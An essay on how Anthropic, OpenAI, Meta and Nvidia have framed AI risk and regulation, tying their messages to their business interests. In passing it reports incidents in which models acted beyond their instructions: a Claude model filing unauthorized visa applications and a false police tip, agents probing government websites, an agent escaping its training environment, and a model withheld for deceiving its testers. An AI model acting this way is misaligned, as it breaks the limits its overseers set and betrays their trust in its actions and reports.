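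Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial," because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the pause would use up half of it. But outsiders can't see how the company is using its computers during the pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would blow the whistle. The embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic lets them report on how it uses its computing power.

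If Amodei has described the delay accurately, it is better evidence of concern than Meta's delay of Muse. Muse had to be secure to sell, whereas no customer was waiting to try the model Anthropic postponed, so reassuring buyers is a less likely motive. Part of the motive could still be commercial, since Anthropic would lose its most valuable property if the weights were stolen.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. This gap is to be expected from a company that thinks slowing down alone achieves little, but it means that Anthropic's present conduct falls well short of what its chief executive considers prudent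 for the industry.

Anthropic kept building stronger models throughout the year. In the week of the June essay, it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei is open about this, writing in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

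In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had been misusing government websites. On 8 October, nine days after the labs signed the White House accord, the company told the State Department that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that officials had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked any department systems. Philadelphia police had also received a false homicide tip from Claude Haiku 4.5. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

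The timing was embarrassing for Anthropic, which asks governments to require prompt reporting of incidents. Curi and colleagues date the discovery only to late September, so it is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic knew of the cases on the day of the accord. The State Department waited at least eight days to hear about its visa forms. The White House task force on superintelligence called the episode "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional," but it named no penalty.

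Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) the next day. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. It had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It also restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

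Anthropic had already struggled to find out what its models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one from January, which staff found only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. This search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. The visa applications don't contradict this result, because Anthropic considers them milder. But the company took weeks or months to notice the incidents, even though it had complete records and good reasons to look.

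This makes Anthropic look less careful than it claims to be. It also supports Anthropic's warnings about the technology, since even the developer could not keep track of what its models were doing. After October, an official could reasonably trust the company less and take its warnings more seriously.

### The draft bill

A week later, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), labs could pay their own evaluators,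 provided that the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subject.

Anthropic's draft bill angered supporters of AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. He thought that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, which is close to a charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. Because it would override so much state law, he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing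 nothing.

The figure of 50 casualties, which attracted attention, matches California law and is not in itself lax. But California uses it to help define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used it to limit when the government could act. The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" limited this much further. A court might well decide that even the catastrophic swarm Amodei forecast in September was not imminent, because it was 6 to 12 months away. The draft would also have required officials to show in advance what a model was likely to do, which Anthropic has said since 2023 is very hard to know.

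Anthropic replied that the bill contained the proposals it had been promoting publicly since June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative framework that accompanied Amodei's essay of the same name, did combine a power to block models with a warning against overly broad regulatory power. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said congressional staff had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody opens a negotiation with an ideal bill, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a starting point.

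Within days, the company said it would revise part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's public position is now clearly stronger than its private draft was. Since the change followed a leak, officials have reason to compare Anthropic's essays with the text it gives legislators.

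### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Critics have long objected that a company that believed Anthropic's warnings would not build the technology. Anthropic answered in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models, because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models are dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument, because nobody could have studied a swarm of hacking agents with the models of 2022. But Amodei now proposes that every frontier lab admit embedded evaluators. If they all do, researchers can study frontier models at a company that would have built them anyway, which weakens this reason for Anthropic to build its own.

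Anthropic's other argument is that someone else will build powerful AI if it doesn't. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on this, supposing that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic gets there first and 60% of the time if anyone else does. Staying in the race then looks better than dropping out, but by less than the 20-point difference suggests, because Anthropic might not win. If it has a one in four chance of being first, staying in raises the odds of a good outcome only from 60% to 65%. If competition from Anthropic also makes its rivals hasty enough to lower their odds from 60% to 53%, that gain disappears.

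Amodei believes that Anthropic improves its rivals' odds of developing AI safely through a "race to the top," in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take an interest in it. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field." Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that by Amodei's own account a company can drive the race to the top without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Amodei's evidence, which is mostly his own experience of recruiting, suggests that rivals copy some practices, but it can't show whether those practices make up for the faster race.

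His remaining promise is to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that safe AI is impossible. Outsiders could have used published capability levels to check whether Anthropic kept its 2023 promise to pause. The new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have not said what would change their minds.

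## OpenAI's statements and conduct

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was warning about AI before OpenAI existed. In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published two posts on his blog about "superhuman machine intelligence." Dario Amodei read the drafts. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called such a system "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought it was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, because it needed the same resources, than to do so out of hatred.

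In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman AI systems. He suggested that, past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He also wanted the first superhuman system to have built-in rules against harming humanity, but admitted that "we currently don't know how to implement any of this." Some people feared that regulation would let another country build such a system first, and Altman replied that America's head start was too large for a little regulation to undo. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) treated the post as part of a trend of calls for regulation.

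Altman had already taken a position on all four questions in the debate over AI risk. He believed that the risk was enormous, that nobody knew how to align AI systems, that governments were responsible, and that they should regulate. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, which gave developers a larger share of the responsibility. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. Anthropic later gave much the same reason for building AI while warning about its risks.

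### The requests of 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical." He proposed a new agency and a combination of licensing and testing before companies release their models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

Six days later he and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It cited "the possibility of existential risk" and called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects and could restrict their deployment. The founders also suggested, more than three years before Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, that the leading developers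 might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. At the end of the month Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority."

Altman still considered the risk extreme, as he had in 2015, and the founders still called the safety of superintelligence an "open research question." Their policy, however, was now much more detailed. OpenAI asked for strict international rules on products it didn't yet have, but wanted to exempt models below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. It thought the risks of the systems then on sale were in line with those of other internet technologies.

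The founders also argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, because costs were falling and more developers were joining in. They said stopping it might take a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. If they were right, a developer that quit would accomplish little. But the inspections they proposed would also require governments to track who was using large amounts of computing power and energy, so their proposal is in some tension with their argument that development would be hard to stop.

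### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work out how to align systems smarter than people. It gave them four years and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The deadline suggested that OpenAI thought the problem was hard but that a well-funded group could solve it by 2027.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, the same week that OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-4o. The company disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new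 model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

Leike had fallen out with his employer and joined Anthropic later that month, so one might discount his view of OpenAI's culture. His complaint about computing power is harder to dismiss, because he ran the team and knew what it received. The reply Axios quoted was about future releases and didn't address it. OpenAI hadn't announced that alignment was turning out to be easier than it had thought, which would have been a good reason to close the team early.

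### The turn of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. That March OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It called for staying ahead of China and protecting people's access to AI from "layers of laws and bureaucracy," and it asked for preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. In May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be to America's chances in the AI race. Altman, who had proposed AI licences to the Senate two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous."

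This was a change in both policy and responsibility, because the government was now supposed to be more a partner than a licensor. Altman had also reversed his argument about foreign competition. In 2015 he argued that America's lead was a reason not to fear regulation, but by 2025 he argued that the lead was small enough to be a reason to avoid it. Changing one's mind about this is legitimate, and it has no bearing on how hard alignment is.

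Altman's tone about the risk softened too. In 2015 he had feared something like the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He still wanted researchers to solve alignment first and companies to make superintelligence cheap afterwards, according to Xony's summary in *Sam Altman on Singularity*. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

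Altman had some evidence for being calmer, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT without a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's 2023 reasoning, though, a few years without one are weak evidence.

In October 2025 Altman told an audience at the Progress Conference that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Three weeks later OpenAI published a sterner document, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which treated the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It said that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it robustly, and that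 this required more technical work.

OpenAI expected such systems because AI had gone within a few years from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. It thought its best systems were closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. Even so, it wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on nearly all uses of current technology and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. It doubted that ordinary regulation could do much about superintelligence, and proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments instead. Its warnings about risk were again about as strong as in 2023, but it did not renew its earlier proposal for licensing.

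### The mission statement

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 drew attention to a change in the mission stated in its tax filings. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), the forms for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The form for 2024, released in November 2025, says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He also warns that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

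Ebrahim makes a good point about accountability, but the missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI's beliefs changed. The shorter wording appears in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company didn't invent it for its investors. The deletion of the promise to be unconstrained by financial return probably matters more. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured, and a company whose shareholders can earn unlimited profits can hardly make that promise. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had innovated on its corporate structure around an "invariant" mission. That is a fair description of the goal of benefiting humanity, but a much less fair one of the promise about financial return.

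### Principles and a plan, spring 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It discusses safety mostly under resilience, where Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to make sure they had "sufficiently solved" serious alignment problems "before proceeding further." He didn't specify who would decide whether the problems were sufficiently solved.

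Altman also looked back at GPT-2, a language model whose parameters OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. He now called that "a misplaced worry," but a useful one because it led the company to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each generation of models and learning from how people use it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company can't predict every alignment problem from theory, so it has to test systems in the real world. This practice has the same weakness as LeCun's plan to correct flaws as they appear. Altman seems aware of this, because he added that OpenAI must also make its systems safe and do technical alignment work.

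Much of the document is about power. Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralized way, and he preferred the second. The Decoder noted that he left out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. Under his version of decentralization, OpenAI can remain a central supplier as long as everyone has access to its products.

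Six weeks later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan titled *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that "alignment is itself a hard research problem," and they wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety needed time to catch up. They also made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals. They thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

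They connected the two by arguing that people need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. This implies that alignment is hard, since an easy problem would not require automated researchers. The argument is also circular unless the first automated researchers can be trusted. If a misaligned model helps to align its successor, people have to catch its mistakes, even though they needed the model because they could not make enough progress without it. Altman and Pachocki required the system to stay steerable and accountable, which is part of what alignment research is meant to achieve.

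### The halts of 2026

OpenAI first stopped training in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. That month Altman said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). In August the company said it had halted work on a new model, Astra, partly because an agent had escaped from its training environment. Astra might also have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires the company to slow development. A post on the Drudge Retort, a site that collects links, quotes the announcement (lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). OpenAI had launched Astra by early September.

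On 12 September, Altman backed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, within hours of its publication. Three weeks earlier, he had told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a few companies control AI and everyone else loses their say, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* interpreted the remarks as a reference to Amodei. Altman supports a joint slowdown despite this fear, which is Zuckerberg's reason for rejecting one.

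On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

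Three days after the pause, news outlets reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's next version, which it had planned to launch in October. The version had not met the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which relies on The New York Times. Outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a cancellation, while the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay. The difference matters in judging how much OpenAI gave up, because a company that cancels one version may only be moving its customers to the next.

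The cancellation fits Zuckerberg's theory that the market rewards safety, since few customers want an agent that deceives them. The training pause, like Anthropic's, is better evidence of alarm. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost," but outsiders can't estimate how much the pause set it back without knowing how long it lasted. OpenAI also kept selling AI. Astra had been on the market for only a few weeks, and the company held DevDay, its developer conference, at the end of the month.

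### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles: "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

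To measure how smart a model is, they suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. A language model reads a real text and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity on that text is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little compute, and the comparison between models is fair if everyone uses the same text and splits it into tokens the same way.

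Perplexity suits the proposal less well than that suggests. The limits are supposed to be relative to people, but Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat humans at this task, so parity with people is no use as a limit on this scale. A developer can also make a model much more capable by training it to carry out tasks or giving it tools, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. And an obedient model may have the same perplexity as a treacherous one. OpenAI seems to accept this last point, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure.

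Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. But the second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer, which no American law does. That would constrain developers if an independent party judged the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for wishing that someone could do something about the pace of AI progress. OpenAI answers that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules.

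The essay changed OpenAI's policy again, this time towards a limit on capability. In 2023 the founders had listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as one of three needs. But given Altman and Brockman's warning about perfectly aligned AI, success in alignment research would no longer be enough to justify building a superintelligence.

### Three explanations

OpenAI has asked governments first for licences, then for preemption, and later for a cap on intelligence. Its statements about alignment have hardly changed. Altman didn't know how to achieve it in 2015, and the company called it an open research question in 2023, said it needed more technical work in 2025, and called it a hard research problem in 2026. OpenAI has kept developing frontier models throughout. When it has asked for strict rules, it has set the threshold above the products it was selling at the time,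 even as those products became far more powerful.

New evidence could explain the swings. If it did, OpenAI's warnings would get stronger after jumps in capability or serious failures, whoever was in the White House, and the changes would concern the risk or the difficulty of alignment. This explains the second half of 2026 well, since each halt followed a specific failure, but it explains 2025 poorly, because OpenAI asked for less regulation while saying that capabilities were rising fast. The company could reply that it had learned from deployment that existing models were manageable, as it had with GPT-2. That would justify light rules for existing models, but Altman had rejected prior approval in general.

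If commercial and political circumstances drove OpenAI's statements, its policy positions would change with the government in power and the company's needs, while its description of the danger would stay much the same. That is roughly what happened between 2023 and 2025. The timing of individual documents also fits this explanation, though less closely. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* noted that the November 2025 warning came as OpenAI was preparing major commercial moves, and The Decoder interpreted the 2026 principles as also serving to justify unusual business decisions. These cases are weak evidence, because a company of OpenAI's size is nearly always preparing some commercial move.

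In September 2026, OpenAI had reasons both to pause training and to continue. A company that simply followed the president would not have paused. But lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down, the midterm elections were six weeks away, and OpenAI had just had to warn federal agencies about its own agents. Either fear or embarrassment could lead a company to pause training within hours of such a disclosure.

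OpenAI has sent conflicting messages in the same period, as would be expected if the differences came from speakers and audiences. Altman played down the risk of AI takeover at a conference about progress three weeks before the company called the risks potentially catastrophic. He was also more explicit about the difficulty of alignment when he wrote with his chief scientist in June 2026 than when he wrote alone in April. Brockman, who signed the November essay, has also given money to a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws. Altman gave opposite answers at the two Senate hearings even though the chamber was the same. But a Democrat chaired the first and a Republican the second, and Cruz's question made it fairly clear which answer he hoped for, so the effects of audience and politics are hard to separate there.

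Circumstances probably explain most of OpenAI's turn in 2025, and the audience probably explains some of the differences in tone. The halts of 2026, especially those in training, are the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders learned something that worried them. The call for shared limits is harder to interpret, because a company would make it if it were alarmed, but also if it had slowed down and wanted its rivals to do the same. OpenAI could make the call more informative by proposing a first threshold low enough to restrict its own next model.

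## Whether each company's message suits its business

Commercial and political circumstances probably explain much of what OpenAI told governments in 2025, and critics explain Anthropic's warnings and Meta's calm in the same way. That explanation holds only if each company gains when officials believe its message, which depends on how the company makes money and how strict rules would affect that income.

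### Where the money comes from

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). For years this let Meta give its models away. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model," so open release did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a competitor's. Meta has since closed its best models, including Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" when Meta (2026) reported its third-quarter results. The company expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow has turned negative.

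Anthropic sells access to its models, mostly to businesses, many of which use Claude to write software. In October it filed an S-1, the document an American company must submit before it sells shares to the public, and it plans to list on the Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The filing shows $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss is mostly an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising value (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Fortune reported in November that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mainly on computing. With those commitments, Anthropic can't easily afford a long gap between models.

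OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to the public and access to its models to businesses. In March 2026 it said that it had more than 50 million subscribers and took in $2 billion a month. It has also started showing advertisements. Its share listing is now expected in 2027, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with open-weight models that customers can run without paying either of them.

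Nvidia has the simplest interest, which is to sell more chips. It reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, $107.6 billion of it from data centres, so almost any slowdown in training would reduce its sales. American export controls have limited its sales in China since 2022. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and the more companies run such models themselves, the more of them need chips.

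| | What strict rules could cost | What strict rules could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delays to its new frontier models; limits on any return to open weights | Time to catch up, if the rules hold back the leaders |
| Anthropic | Late releases while computing bills fall due; slower self-improvement | Rivals forced to pay for practices it already has |
| OpenAI | Late releases; duties covering a very large public product | Fewer cheap competitors; company when it pauses |
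| Nvidia | Lower chip sales | Very little |

### How a warning can pay

The most common argument is about fixed costs, which don't vary with a company's size. Amodei's November plan would require audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," VandeHei and Allen reported. He thought the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now adopting.

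Suppose a law makes every developer spend $50 million a year on audits. A large lab sells $50 billion a year and a start-up sells $100 million, and each keeps 20% of its sales as profit. The lab's profit falls by 0.5%, from $10 billion to $9.95 billion. The start-up's profit of $20 million becomes a loss of $30 million, and it closes. If its customers move to the lab, the lab earns an extra $20 million in profit a year, so three such closures would earn it more than the audits cost.

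The law can prevent this by exempting small companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it favoured had exemptions based on revenue or training cost. California's law, for instance, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the example, that would spare the start-up completely, while the lab would still lose $50 million. But a company with $600 million in revenue would still lose 8% of it. A revenue exemption also would not cover a large bank that customises a small open model, so to protect Sacks's custom models, the exemption must also depend on the model.

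At the frontier, audit fees are a minor obstacle compared with the cost of computing. A newcomer that can raise the tens of billions of dollars needed to compete with Anthropic can also afford $50 million. The fixed-cost argument therefore matters most for companies some way below the frontier, which are the ones an exemption can cover.

Delays cost companies far more than audits do, and they cost the leaders most. Anthropic's revenue was more than $5 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second. If that growth came from new models and a rule had delayed it by three months, Anthropic would have lost about a hundred times the cost of the audit in the example. A leader might still welcome a limit on the pace of development if it kept rivals from getting ahead. That would depend on the kind of limit, because a cap on capability would make the leader wait while the others caught up.

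Warnings can also work as advertising. A developer that holds back a model because it is too good at breaking into computers is also telling customers that the model is good with software. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggested that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. A reputation for caution may also attract business customers and the researchers whom the labs compete to hire.

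Some warnings work much better as advertising than others. A warning about misuse implies that the model is powerful and obedient, but a developer that says its model filed false visa applications or deceived its testers is admitting to a defect. Advertising is therefore a fairly good explanation for what Anthropic said about Mythos, but a poor one for what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about misalignment.

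Frightening the public also carries a business risk. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was feeding hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres across the United States. Amodei answered that people distrust AI companies because the companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised. Whatever the cause, a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing needs those data centres.

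Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees a different advantage. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. Her criticism is fair for military uses and for data centres' effect on the environment, both of which the companies would rather not discuss. It is less fair for hacking by AI agents, since Amodei based his September essay partly on a real attack.

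### How reassurance can pay

A company that persuades officials that AI is manageable faces fewer rules. For Meta, which had 3.64 billion daily users in September, even a modest requirement for each agent could become expensive. Developers that release open weights have another reason to be reassuring, because a law requiring them to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban open release. Meta therefore had good reason to say that the dangers were theoretical while its strategy depended on open release.

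Reassurance can reduce liability too. In American negligence law, a company is usually liable for harm it could have foreseen, and a chief executive who has published essays predicting a catastrophe will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Investors' lawsuits create the opposite incentive, because a company that has disclosed a risk is better protected if the harm occurs. Some of the text in the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is there because lawyers wanted it. That section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

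### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." This happens because a few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule and will work for it, while each consumer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler thought industries wanted subsidies and price-fixing from the state, as well as control over the entry of rivals and over substitute products. For a company that sells closed models, a licensing system could control entry, and limits on open weights would suppress a substitute.

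One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new airline onto America's main routes since 1938. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) applies the same example to AI. It describes capture as companies taking control of the people who enforce a law they can't repeal. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, replies that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them. He calls the result "regulatory robbery." Stigler's definition covers both cases, but Carney's distinction usefully directs attention to who drafts the law. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked a month after his column.

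Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, added the moral side in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers made money. Yandle thought that regulation lasted when it had support of both kinds. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI and cast as bootleggers the chief executives who stood to profit from new barriers to entry. (Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a stake in the matter too.)

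A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence of whether drinking on Sundays did harm. In the same way, Amodei could be right about alignment while making money from the rules he proposes, and Zuckerberg could be right while saving money by opposing them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to describing Amodei as both a Baptist and a bootlegger. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make its competitors adopt testing and auditing that it already does. He also argues that Amodei will revise the proposals if they get in the way, and writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

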